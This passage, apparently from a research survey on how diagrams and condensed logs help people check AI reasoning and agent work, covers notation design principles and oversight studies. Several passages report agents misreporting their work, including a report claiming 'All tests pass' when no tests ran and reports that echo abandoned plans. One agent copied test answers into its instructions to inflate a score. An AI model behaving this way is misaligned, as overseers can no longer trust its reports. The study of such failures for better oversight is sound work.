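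One possible reason is that readers blame a display for the errors it reveals. Of the people who used the graph for verbal puzzles, 23% tied their confidence in it to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% for visual puzzles. One participant stopped trusting the AI after finding a mistake. A reviewer should react this way, but that reaction will lower a product's satisfaction score.

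In the six-format study, the gap between preference and performance is much smaller than it first appears. The plan format got 13 votes for most helpful, two more than plain steps. Plans and sub-questions together got 24 of these votes, but plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect (16 of 50). Preference and performance agreed in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where the graph got the best ratings for satisfaction and for help in finding errors, and its readers also did best.

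People can also like a tree of reasoning when there is no right answer to check. In *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 16 people explored a model's reasoning about everyday ethical dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents. They could edit the reasoning as text or as a tree of topics. They rated the tree's layout higher than text for making the logic easy to understand (6.00 out of 7 against 3.44), and the tree higher for making them aware of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). Pang and colleagues didn't test whether people could identify those assumptions. With the tree, seven participants felt more cautious about the final response and seven felt less cautious.

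### When a diagram should help

The results make sense if a diagram mainly helps people see how steps are connected. It should then help most with mistakes like the wrong divisor in Tony's problem, and less with a false number or description, unless the reader can quickly compare the box with its source. The side panel in the maths study may have helped readers make that comparison, but in the visual puzzles nothing linked a box to the shapes it described.

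A diagram should also help more when there are too many steps to keep in mind, but not so many that the lines are hard to follow. Even with the short arguments in Graphionale, 17.5% of the people who used the graph for verbal puzzles complained about its branches.

So far these are predictions. Zhou and colleagues compared the displays separately for each of their nine kinds of error and found no significant differences. But each student saw only one example of each kind, so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of roughly 30 points or more. The graph might help a lot with missing steps and hardly at all with misread numbers, and the study would probably not show it.

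### Separating layout, interaction and content

Each of the three experiments changed several things at once. In the Graphionale experiment, people who saw the graph also got shortened text and had to point at boxes to read the rest. The maths graph came with colour, a summary and step-by-step controls, and only part of this combination had its own comparison group. In the six-format study, every format contained different text.

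A better experiment would start from one set of written solutions and vary three things independently:

- layout: a list of steps or a graph
- interaction: all the steps visible from the start, or buttons that reveal them one at a time
- wording: full sentences, or keywords with the full sentence available on demand

This gives eight displays, with a separate group of people for each. All eight should show the question in the same place and use the same colours, or none. The solutions should have about ten steps, so a graph with full sentences still fits on a screen. Somebody should check every graph against its text before the experiment.

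Each reviewer could judge eight correct solutions and eight wrong ones. Four of the wrong solutions should have a faulty connection between steps, and four should misread the question. Reviewers would accept or reject each solution and name the first faulty step in any they reject. The researchers would report localization as the share of all wrong solutions for which reviewers named the correct step. They should also record which sentences reviewers open, because a keyword display can't help someone who never reads the sentence behind the keyword.

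Half of all participants see a graph and half see a list, whatever else they see, so eight groups don't require eight times as many people. Under the earlier assumptions about how much judgments vary, about 250 people would be enough to detect a 10-point effect of layout on either kind of error. About 350 would be enough to detect whether the graph helps 10 points more with faulty connections than with misread questions. It would take about 1,000 to detect whether the buttons or the keywords change the graph's benefit by 10 points.

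A separate experiment should test the red marks that flag possible errors, varying the marks and the graph independently. The detector that places the marks should make its usual mistakes, and half of the answers should be correct, including some with many false marks. Otherwise the study would measure how well people follow a detector that is more accurate than any product can offer.

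## Applying notation design principles to machine-made diagrams

An experiment with hundreds of participants is too slow and expensive for most decisions about how a diagram should look, so designers usually rely on general principles that researchers developed for diagrams drawn by people. Many of these principles are still useful when a model draws the diagram, but some depend on facts about human authors that are not true of models.

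### How a diagram saves work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, asked why a diagram can be easier to use than a text with the same content. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if each inference is about equally quick and easy from both. A text and a diagram can be informationally equivalent and still require very different amounts of work.

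A text arranges facts in a sequence, whereas a diagram arranges them by location on a surface. Larkin and Simon worked out how a simple problem-solving program would use each. The program has to search for the facts it needs, recognize that they fit a rule, and apply the rule to infer something new. Their geometry problem has 48 facts, so finding one in a list takes 24 checks on average, and finding the facts for a rule that needs about ten takes around 240. In a diagram, the same ten facts belong to one or two places, so finding them takes 24 to 48 checks.

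"Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words" argues that diagrams help even more with recognition than with search. When someone draws a line across two parallel lines, eight angles appear that aren't in the text, and people can see at once which ones match. But the proof took four geometric inferences with either the diagram or the text.

These figures describe a program rather than people, and they rest on the assumption that seeing takes almost no effort. Larkin and Simon also warn that a diagram has these advantages only if it groups the facts that readers will use together and readers know what to look for. A graph of Tony's problem puts the total and the number of trips next to the average, but this only helps a reviewer who thinks to count the arrows into the total.

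### Two frameworks for judging notations

Thomas Green introduced the cognitive dimensions of notations in 1989, and in 1996 he and Marian Petre developed them into a framework for comparing programming languages. Blackwell and Green (2003) present the dimensions as a vocabulary that designers can use to discuss problems they might otherwise only sense. There are fourteen core dimensions, and five of them matter especially to someone checking a diagram of reasoning:

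- hidden dependencies: one part relies on another, but nothing on the page shows it
- visibility: how easily readers can bring the part they need into view
- role-expressiveness: how easily they can tell what a part is for
- hard mental operations: how much they have to work out or remember in their heads
- viscosity: how much work it takes to change something

The dimensions often conflict. For example, combining ten steps into one box makes a graph easier to take in, but it may hide a dependency. Designers can use the framework to notice such conflicts, but they still have to choose which dimension to favor.

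In *The “Physics” of Notations*, Moody (2009) objected that the cognitive dimensions were vague, hard to apply consistently and too general to yield predictions that an experiment could refute. He proposed nine principles for making a notation cognitively effective, meaning quick, easy and accurate to read.

| Principle | What the designer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semiotic clarity | Give each symbol one meaning and each meaning one symbol | One business notation breaks this rule by using a box inside a box for several different relationships |
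| Perceptual discriminability | Make symbols easy to tell apart | Novices confuse the rectangles and diamonds in database diagrams |
| Semantic transparency | Choose symbols that suggest their meaning | A stick figure for a person |
| Complexity management | Provide ways to divide up large diagrams | A box that opens into a diagram of its own |
| Cognitive integration | Help readers combine several diagrams | An overview that shows where each diagram fits |
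| Visual expressiveness | Use colour, size, texture and position as well as shape | Maps |
| Dual coding | Use text to reinforce the graphics | A number written beside a symbol for "many" |
| Graphic economy | Limit the number of different symbols | About six, if they differ only in shape |
| Cognitive fit | Make different versions for different readers and tasks | A simpler version for novices |

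These principles apply to a notation's set of symbols. Moody explicitly excludes what the symbols should mean and how to arrange a particular diagram.

### What reviews of their use found

*A Systematic Literature Review of Cognitive Dimensions* (Hadhrawi, Blackwell and Church, 2017) searched more than 1,600 publications that cite the cognitive dimensions framework. The review classified 585 as using the framework to discuss a design, and 208 of these concentrated on a single dimension. Another 211 used it to evaluate a finished design, but five of those gave no details of the evaluation and only two reported anything like an objective measurement. A further 521 cited the framework without using it to discuss or evaluate anything. Some papers cited it to support the claim that diagrams are inherently better than text, which the framework's inventors reject.

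Moody's framework has attracted much the same criticism that he made of the cognitive dimensions. Genon, Perrouin and colleagues point out that neither framework comes with a detailed procedure for applying it. Van Der Linden and Hadar (2018) examined 70 applications of Moody's principles in *A Systematic Literature Review of Applications of the Physics of Notation*. Most researchers designing a new notation adopted the principles with little critical thought and reported few verifiable details. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Van Der Linden and Hadar's preliminary review of 37 applications, had found that most papers gave no reason for choosing the framework, and that those that did often repeated Moody's own reasons.

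Very few of the 37 papers involved asking the notation's users what they needed. *User involvement in applications of the PoN* also reports that researchers rarely involved the intended users in testing the result. A separate study of people who use business diagrams found that many of their wishes resembled Moody's principles, so asking users may be unnecessary. However, this finding only supports the principles as a list of what users want, and doesn't show that a notation that follows them leads to fewer mistakes.

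Some of the principles have experimental support. Moody cites research in which dividing software diagrams into modules improved people's understanding and verification by more than 50%. *Visual Notation Design 2.0* (Caire, Genon and colleagues, 2013), which Moody co-authored, proposes involving untrained users in the design of symbols. The reviews are mainly a reason to distrust an unsupported claim that a diagram "follows the Physics of Notations", because two inspectors could apply the same principle to one diagram and disagree about whether it passes.

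### Inspecting one generated graph

Suppose a model turns the report on the web shop's bad week into an argument for removing the software update. Its graph has 24 boxes, all joined by the same kind of arrow, and the main argument runs through five of them:

- update went live on Monday at 9:00 → update slowed the database
- database became slow on Monday at 10:00 → update slowed the database
- update slowed the database → customers left
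- customers left → remove the update

An inspector applying semiotic clarity will see that the arrows have two meanings. The arrow into "customers left" means "caused", while the others mean "is a reason for". Causes and reasons often run in opposite directions. An arrow from "slow pages" to "slow database" would be wrong as a cause, since the database slowed the pages, but correct as a reason, since slow pages are a sign of a slow database. A reviewer who doesn't know which meaning applies can't tell whether the arrow is a mistake. The inspector could ask for solid lines for causes and dashed lines for reasons, with a word on each line so that nobody has to remember the difference.

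The inspector will also object to the graph's 24 boxes. Moody praises an older notation, the data flow diagram, for its limit of five to nine boxes per diagram. The graph could have separate groups for the timing of the slowdown, its effects on sales and other possible causes, plus an overview that links them. Grouping makes each part easier to follow, but a reviewer who never opens a group will miss any error inside it.

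Larkin and Simon's account also suggests putting the boxes for the update and the slowdown side by side, because the reviewer needs to compare when the two happened.

Now suppose the server log shows that the database was already slow on Sunday evening. The update can't have caused that, so the argument fails. But the false time is in the right kind of box with the right kind of arrow, so it passes the inspection. After the improvements, the two times are next to each other in the expected order, which makes the false argument easier to follow than before. If the model had left out an advertising campaign that doubled the shop's traffic on Sunday, the inspection wouldn't reveal that either.

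Moody's principles don't cover a diagram's content, so they weren't meant to catch such errors. To find these errors, someone has to compare the boxes with the log, just as a program that checks a graph needs a correct graph to compare it with.

### Assumptions behind the principles

Moody describes a diagram as a message from a sender to a receiver, which works if the receiver decodes what the sender meant. This assumes that the sender knows what they mean. An engineer who draws an ambiguous arrow can usually tell a colleague what they intended it to show, but a model asked about its arrow may give a post-hoc explanation. The intended message can also be hard to identify. In the class-diagram experiments, DeepSeek-R1's trace sometimes contained one relationship while its diagram showed another. A machine-made diagram may therefore be wrong even when the reader decodes it correctly.

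Larkin and Simon's comparison has a similar condition, that the text and the diagram have the same content. A model that converts text into a diagram can add or drop a step. The diagram may then be easier to use because it leaves out something difficult.

Readers also rely on conventions that stay the same from one diagram to the next. *How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compares the histories of notations in fields such as music, dance, chemistry and programming, and describes three social stages. First, someone invents a notation, often by adapting an older one. It then spreads, and new users change it and argue over it. Finally, institutions settle on a standard form and teach it. A model can skip these stages by making up symbols for a single diagram, so no community of users has a chance to find the ambiguities.

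People don't always use stable conventions in their diagrams either. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models*, found so little consistency in researchers' diagrams of neural networks that they looked for reasons why researchers didn't copy each other. In interviews, readers of these diagrams said they were confused about what order to read them in. Inconsistent symbols are fairly easy to fix in machine-made diagrams, because a program can draw the model's list of boxes and arrows with the same symbols every time. The model may still put an arrow in the wrong category. In one study, most of the errors in the class diagrams, which use a standard notation, were lines of the wrong type.

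Layout is harder to control. Skilled authors use position, size and spacing to show things that the formal symbols don't, such as which steps belong together. Moody calls this secondary notation and cites research by Petre in which its effective use was the main difference between experts and novices. He also warns that readers find accidental differences hard to ignore. In a machine-made graph, a layout program may put two boxes together only to keep the lines from crossing, and a reviewer may assume they are related. A reviewer may also assume that a large box is important when it just contains a long sentence. Designers can avoid some of these misreadings by giving position a fixed meaning, for example by always placing reasons above the conclusions they support.

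Drawing by hand also takes effort, which discourages clutter. Moody suggests that the need to sketch on paper and whiteboards explains why software notations use so few colours and pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of software teams that turned a rough sketch into a finished drawing only when it was important enough to justify the time. A neat diagram was therefore a sign that somebody thought it mattered. A model can produce a neat diagram with 40 boxes as easily as one with eight, so readers can no longer infer from neatness how much care went into a diagram.

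The effort of drawing never limited the size of diagrams very much, though. Moody shows a sprawling database diagram from real use and blames the notation, which gives people no way to divide such diagrams up. Because a model draws quickly, it can also achieve cognitive fit by drawing one version for the web shop's manager and another for its engineers, which few human authors would have time to do.

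The remaining assumption, that a diagram is better if people can read it more easily, is reasonable when the diagram is correct and the reader wants to learn from it. It may not hold for a reviewer, who is reading to find out whether the diagram is correct.

### Can easier reading hide errors?

There are good reasons to think a well-designed diagram can make a flawed argument more convincing. People may take the ease of following an argument as a sign that it is sound. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on how formal notation can give "an impression of rationality" even to people who can't read it. Marshall and colleagues remark that a good-looking diagram may improve a paper's chances in peer review, although they didn't test this. The most direct evidence comes from the highlighting experiment, which used text. Students who saw coloured facts worked faster but accepted more wrong answers.

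But a diagram that saves reviewers from searching leaves them more time and attention for checking. The interactive displays for school maths, for example, helped students find the faulty step without slowing them down. Making material hard to read doesn't reliably make people careful. In the larger law-school experiment, people scored worse with long reasoning traces than with bare answers. A display can also help with one kind of task and not another, as Graphionale's graph did.

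Both arguments are probably right, but about different kinds of ease. A display can make the argument easier to follow, or it can make the decisive check easier to do. Placing the count of Tony's trips beside the three arrows does both. Tidying up the web shop's graph makes the false argument easier to follow, but the reviewer still has to find the server log. On this view, a designer should worry when a change makes a diagram easier to read but no easier to check.

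This is a hypothesis. The experiments on diagrams of reasoning didn't isolate any of Moody's principles, and the reviews of his framework appeared before language models were drawing such diagrams. So there is only indirect evidence on whether following the principles helps people find errors in machine-made diagrams. Researchers could test this by drawing the same correct and faulty arguments in a tidy and an untidy layout, with identical wording, and showing the source beside the boxes to half the participants in each group. If tidiness only persuades people, they will accept more arguments in the tidy layout, both right and wrong. If the hypothesis is correct, showing the source should reduce how many wrong arguments people accept in the tidy layout.

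### Diagrams for people and diagrams for models

A diagram can also be meant for a model, which may use it to solve a problem or read another system's output. A diagram is good if it helps its intended user, by improving a model's answer or a human reviewer's judgment, even if it doesn't help the other.

*Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (Ando and Mineshima, 2026) tests whether a kind of diagram that helps people also helps models. It uses syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All B are C; some A are B; therefore some A are C." In earlier experiments, people reasoned better about syllogisms when they had Euler diagrams, which draw each category as a circle. The diagram for "All B are C" places the B circle inside the C circle, which helps prevent people from misreading the premise as "All C are B", a mistake called a conversion error.

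The researchers gave 285 syllogisms to two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. The models had to say whether the conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither. They always saw the sentences, sometimes with each premise also written in set notation, drawn as lines made of typed characters, or shown as an Euler diagram. Judging by the percentages in the paper, a conversion error would give the wrong answer on 19 of the problems.

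| Added to the sentences | Claude, all problems | Claude, conversion problems | GPT-4o-mini, all problems | GPT-4o-mini, conversion problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 16 of 19 | 68.8% | 10 of 19 |
| Set notation | 84.6% | 16 of 19 | 71.2% | 9 of 19 |
| Line diagrams | 81.1% | 13 of 19 | 64.9% | 8 of 19 |
| Euler diagrams | 84.2% | 14 of 19 | 67.0% | 7 of 19 |

Neither kind of diagram improved overall accuracy. On the conversion problems, where diagrams help people, both models did slightly worse with diagrams, but only by two or three problems each.

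Claude's total score barely changed with Euler diagrams, although it did better on some kinds of problem and worse on others. It recognized all 95 contradictions, up from 88, but only 54 of the 95 cases where the conclusion neither followed from the premises nor contradicted them, down from 60. The diagrams may have made Claude more inclined to give a definite answer, rather than changing how well it reasons.

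The study is evidence that a benefit for people doesn't automatically carry over to models, but it can't settle whether diagrams help models in general. Ando and Mineshima allowed the models to reply only with a label, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning, and current models are far more capable than those tested. In a 2024 experiment on largely the same task, the two researchers and their colleagues had found that Euler diagrams could help. They suspect the results differ because the experiments used different models.

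*Toward a Machine Bertin* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026) argues that models may need their own design principles. Keith-Norambuena points out that the standard guidelines for charts all derive from human vision, whereas models divide an image into patches and process it in ways they learned in training. The title refers to Jacques Bertin, whose 1967 book *Semiology of Graphics* described how position, size, colour and other visual features convey information. Moody's principles build on Bertin's work.

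Keith-Norambuena's evidence includes a test in which GPT-4 described trends in charts fairly well but had trouble reading single values, which people usually find easy. In another test, scatterplots helped GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 analyse data that they also had as numbers. He concludes that some pictures might suit models well, even if those designed for people don't. He proposes a research programme and doesn't claim to know what the design principles would be.

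A rule based on GPT-4's mistakes may already be obsolete, because models change every few months while human eyesight stays the same. Keith-Norambuena accepts that machine vision is unstable and sees this as another reason not to assume that human principles apply. His evidence also concerns charts. A diagram of reasoning is simpler for a model, because software can supply its boxes and arrows as a written list instead of a picture. He objects that converting pictures to text leaves the question of machine-oriented design unanswered, but that doesn't matter to someone who only needs the model to receive the right steps.

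If a person and a model both use a diagram, the software should produce the picture and the written list of its arrows from the same data. Otherwise, the reviewer might approve a picture with the correct arrow while another system acts on a list in which that arrow is reversed.

### Requirements to add for machine-made diagrams

Moody's principles remain a sensible minimum, since an arrow with two meanings doesn't help any reader. Machine-made diagrams also need safeguards where the principles' assumptions fail. The safeguards proposed below have not been tested for their effect on reviewers' ability to find errors.

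| Proposed requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Link every box and arrow to the passage it came from, and mark any that have no source | The model can add, drop or change steps |
| Mark claims that nobody has checked | A neat drawing looks like careful work |
| Let a program choose the symbols, and show a legend | The model can use a symbol differently each time |
| Give position a fixed meaning, and state it | Readers see meaning in accidental layout |
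| Limit the number of boxes in view, and list what the diagram leaves out | Drawing more boxes costs the model almost nothing |

Each arrow needs its own link to the source because models make many of their mistakes in the connections. For "update slowed the database → customers left", the link should lead to the sentence in the report stating that customers left because of the slowdown. If the report only mentions the two events one after the other, the diagram should show that the model added the connection.

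Some indirect evidence supports source links. Class diagrams became slightly more accurate when models had to quote the requirements and follow similar rules. But people seldom click on an AI's sources, so it may be better to show the passage beside the box. The highlighting experiment also suggests that visible links can reassure people who haven't checked them. Sources can also be wrong. If the web shop's report gives the wrong time for the slowdown, a link to the report will make the mistake look correct, and readers will be able to find it only if there is a link to the server log.

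A mark for unchecked claims records only that no person or program has compared the claim with its source, whereas the red marks in ReasonDiag are a detector's guesses about where the errors are. In the web shop's graph, "database became slow on Monday at 10:00" would carry the mark until somebody had compared it with the log. If all 24 boxes carried the mark, reviewers would probably stop noticing it, so designers might begin by marking the premises that the conclusion depends on most. Once someone has checked a claim, the diagram should show what they compared it with, because "checked against the report" and "checked against the server log" would justify very different degrees of confidence.

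## Testing displays of long agent work

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as opening web pages, running programs and editing files. It may work for an hour and then hand over a result, a short report and a log of its actions. A reviewer must then accept or reject the result, but few people will read the whole log.

An agent's report is a poor substitute for the record of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions with coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and on average the agent's report referred to about one action in eleven. One agent reported "All tests pass", although it had only searched the test files, not run them. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 people who use coding agents and found that most review the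 work only after the agent has finished, and that they doubt the agents' summaries.

So reviewers sample. Of the 14 researchers who took part in a study by Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, 13 said they skim and pick out what looks important, and only two said they read a run's outputs from beginning to end. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, describes other shortcuts, such as reading the agent's plan instead of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results suggest that this one is risky. Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, and the further they strayed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the actions. A reviewer who compares the two may therefore find a good match when neither describes what happened. (The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six types.)

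An early choice can also spoil a result even when every later step looks sound. One researcher told Suh and colleagues about discovering by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000, an error that could have occurred even if the agent analysed those 20 perfectly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between where an error entered and where it showed. When the diagnostic tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) picked the wrong step as the source of a failure, it picked one that was too late 81% of the time.

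### What people missed in an ordinary log

Sometimes the right result also depends on preferences the user never stated. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in the first of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

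They ran three tasks at once. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them then got the right answer.

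Ticket prices also varied by day. The three people who noticed this wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the time. With the recipes, one person saw that the agent had found five of the six and decided that was good enough.

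These figures measure the person and the agent together. People could change the plan or try again, and sometimes they noticed a problem that the agent then failed to fix. The study also didn't compare the log with another display, so it shows that people who had the log missed errors, but not how much the log's design contributed.

### Three shorter displays

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of condensing the log. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, with arrows that marked their order rather than steps of reasoning. A "citation" display was a short paragraph with underlined phrases that linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

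The researchers made these displays by hand and deliberately kept the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, they ticked that requirement in the display.

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

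(The counts follow from the reported percentages.)

This ranking is weak evidence because each display came with its own three tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The scoring also differed. When people answered that they had insufficient information, the researchers counted this as correct for both wrong results in the citation display, but for only one wrong result in each of the other displays.

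People's written explanations of their decisions are more informative. Those who accepted wrong results often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this kind of judgment. Looking up each hike and then comparing the ratings is a sensible way to choose one, but the sequence doesn't show whether the agent misread a rating. With the specification, by contrast, some people couldn't tell how its items fitted into the process. Participants went back to the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

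### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on its evidence led to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the ordinary log and four with the new display, with about five minutes for each. Half of the results were wrong.

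Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Readers can use the reported averages to work out where the two extra correct judgments came from.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
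| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays. The new display's small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People also found errors about 40 seconds faster with it, a medium-sized effect (−0.65 standard deviations), but the 95% interval includes zero.

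The rise in confidence when people accepted wrong results is larger (0.85 standard deviations), though its interval only just excludes zero. With the ordinary log, people were less sure about the wrong results they accepted than about the right ones, so their hesitation was a useful warning, but they were about equally sure of both with the new display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled participants. A tick beside an unmet requirement repeats the agent's mistake but looks like the result of a check. They also point out that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. People with less time or patience would depend more on the display.

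Participants valued the list of assumptions. One used it to see that the agent had chosen the most common of several dog breeds, which would have taken a lot of reading to find in the log. But somebody had written the list by hand, and a product would need software that can recognize assumptions the agent never mentioned.

### Defects that pass the tests

Passing tests can also reassure programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible failure, where the supplied tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect. The instructions explained that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

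Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. Nearly everyone checked beyond the supplied tests, but usually not in a way that could reveal the defect.

In one task, the program was supposed to calculate a gym member's balance from charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" could easily miss the error. A better test is a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

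| How far the reviewer got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Ran further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

A display that made evidence easier to interpret might have helped in the five cases where the reviewer misread it. In 34 of the 43 cases, the reviewer had never produced the evidence and needed help working out what to test.

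The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence was above 4 in both tasks. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when people fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, but this doesn't show that slower checking works better, because the longer time includes the repair.

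After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second half they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks produced evidence of the defect. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, or they may just have had more practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as tentative because only six people contributed to the second result.

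### Why looking up facts is a different test

Some displays of agent work have produced much better results, but on an easier task. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, an interface that separates an agent's log into an activity feed, a timeline, files and commands. Eight people answered questions about runs of 19 to 40 minutes, such as what the agent had spent its time on or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with 93% accuracy using AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% using an existing dashboard. The differences were statistically significant, although one person's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap.

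In this study, the researchers chose the questions and told participants where to find the relevant information. A reviewer looking for errors has to choose the questions themselves, and most people in the Python study went wrong at that step. Faster lookup helps once a reviewer suspects that refunds are missing, but it doesn't help them notice the problem in the first place.

In one run from the AgentGUI study, the agent had to write instructions that would help a model answer medical questions. It copied answers to the practice questions into the instructions, and the model then scored 100% on those questions but only 42% on new ones. Someone could correctly report how long the agent worked and which file it wrote without noticing that it had cheated. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask participants to judge whether the work was sound.

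Other evaluations have similar limits. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) had five people search logs for features such as a command the agent had repeated at least 20 times. Suh and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding of an agent's decisions much higher with Atlas, which draws the run as a tree that includes rejected options. However, the third Magentic-UI study suggests that people can feel surer without catching more errors.

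### A procedure for testing a display

Seeded errors are especially useful here because natural ones are hard to label in a long log. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators reached only moderate agreement about which steps were faulty.

Suppose a web shop asks an agent to work out how much money it lost in a bad week. Researchers could seed three different problems:

| Problem | What the agent does | What reveals it | What counts as detection |
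|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defect | Ignores refunds, but its tests pass | A fully refunded order still counts as income | The reviewer names the refunds |
| Visible failure | Carries on after the program that reads Friday's orders stops with an error | The error message, or the missing day in the table | The reviewer names the missing day |
| Unstated assumption | Compares the bad week with the week before, when the shop had a sale | The dates in the calculation and the shop's sales calendar | The reviewer mentions the choice of week |

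The test could then run as follows:

1. Prepare six tasks of this kind, each with a correct run and three faulty ones. Insert each fault where it would naturally arise, and let the agent redo everything after that point so that the later steps fit.
2. Give each reviewer all six tasks once, with three correct runs and one run for each kind of problem. Vary the order, because a visible failure may put people on their guard.
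3. Give half the reviewers the ordinary log and the other half the new display. Both groups need access to the evidence that reveals each problem. If software will fill in the ticks and assumptions in the real product, use that software in the test, including its mistakes.
4. Record which steps, files and sources each reviewer opens and which tests they run. Click records are probably enough, since neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably showed who would fix a defect in the Python study.
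5. Ask for a verdict, the reason for it and a percentage for confidence. Stop the clock at the verdict, before any repairs.
6. Afterwards, ask whether the reviewer would have made the same assumption. Somebody who noticed the choice of week and was happy with it hasn't missed an error.

The records of what reviewers opened help explain the misses. If reviewers never open the refunded order, the display should lead them to it. If they open it and still accept the result, the display should make clearer what the total should have been. If they miss the visible failure, either they are barely reading or the display hides error messages. The correct runs show whether any improvement in catching errors comes with more false alarms.

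Researchers should also compare how confident people are in the right results they accept and in the wrong ones, as the third Magentic-UI study did. They will need many more participants than that study had. Detecting a rise from 39% to 59% in the share of silent defects caught would take about 94 reviewers per display, because each reviewer sees only one silent defect.

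## Measuring with model raters and training for checkability

A human test of one display can take nearly a hundred reviewers per group, so many researchers have language models judge the answers instead. These model raters can judge thousands of answers in a few hours. Developers can also use the raters' judgments to train a model, rewarding it for explanations that help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. Both uses assume that what helps a model rater also helps a person.

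### The balanced verifiability score

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a justification helps a rater judge an answer. A justification is the reasoning or explanation a user sees with the answer. A rater first judges each answer without its justification, and then the same rater, or a comparable one, judges it with the justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was right. The score is the average of the four groups' accuracies in the second round.

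Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 160 of them correctly. Without justifications, a rater accepts 140 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. With justifications, the rater's judgments are correct this often (the numbers are invented):

| | First judgment right | First judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 133 of 140 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| **Answer wrong** | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

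The balanced score is (95 + 60 + 65 + 20) / 4 = 60%, whereas plain accuracy is 162 out of 200, or 81%. A rater who accepted everything would get 80% on plain accuracy but only 50% on the balanced score. With equal weighting, a model that is usually right can't earn a high score by getting raters to agree with it.

But the score can also mislead. A rater that never reads the justifications scores 50% if it repeats its first judgments exactly, because it gets 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two. If it judges every answer afresh with the same ability, it scores about 69%. The 60% in the example lies between these, so it is not evidence that the justifications helped. In fact they didn't help, since the rater accepted more right answers (91% instead of 87.5%) but also more wrong ones (57.5% instead of 50%), and d′ stayed at about 1.1. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same raters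 judge in the same way, and the acceptance rates should appear beside them.

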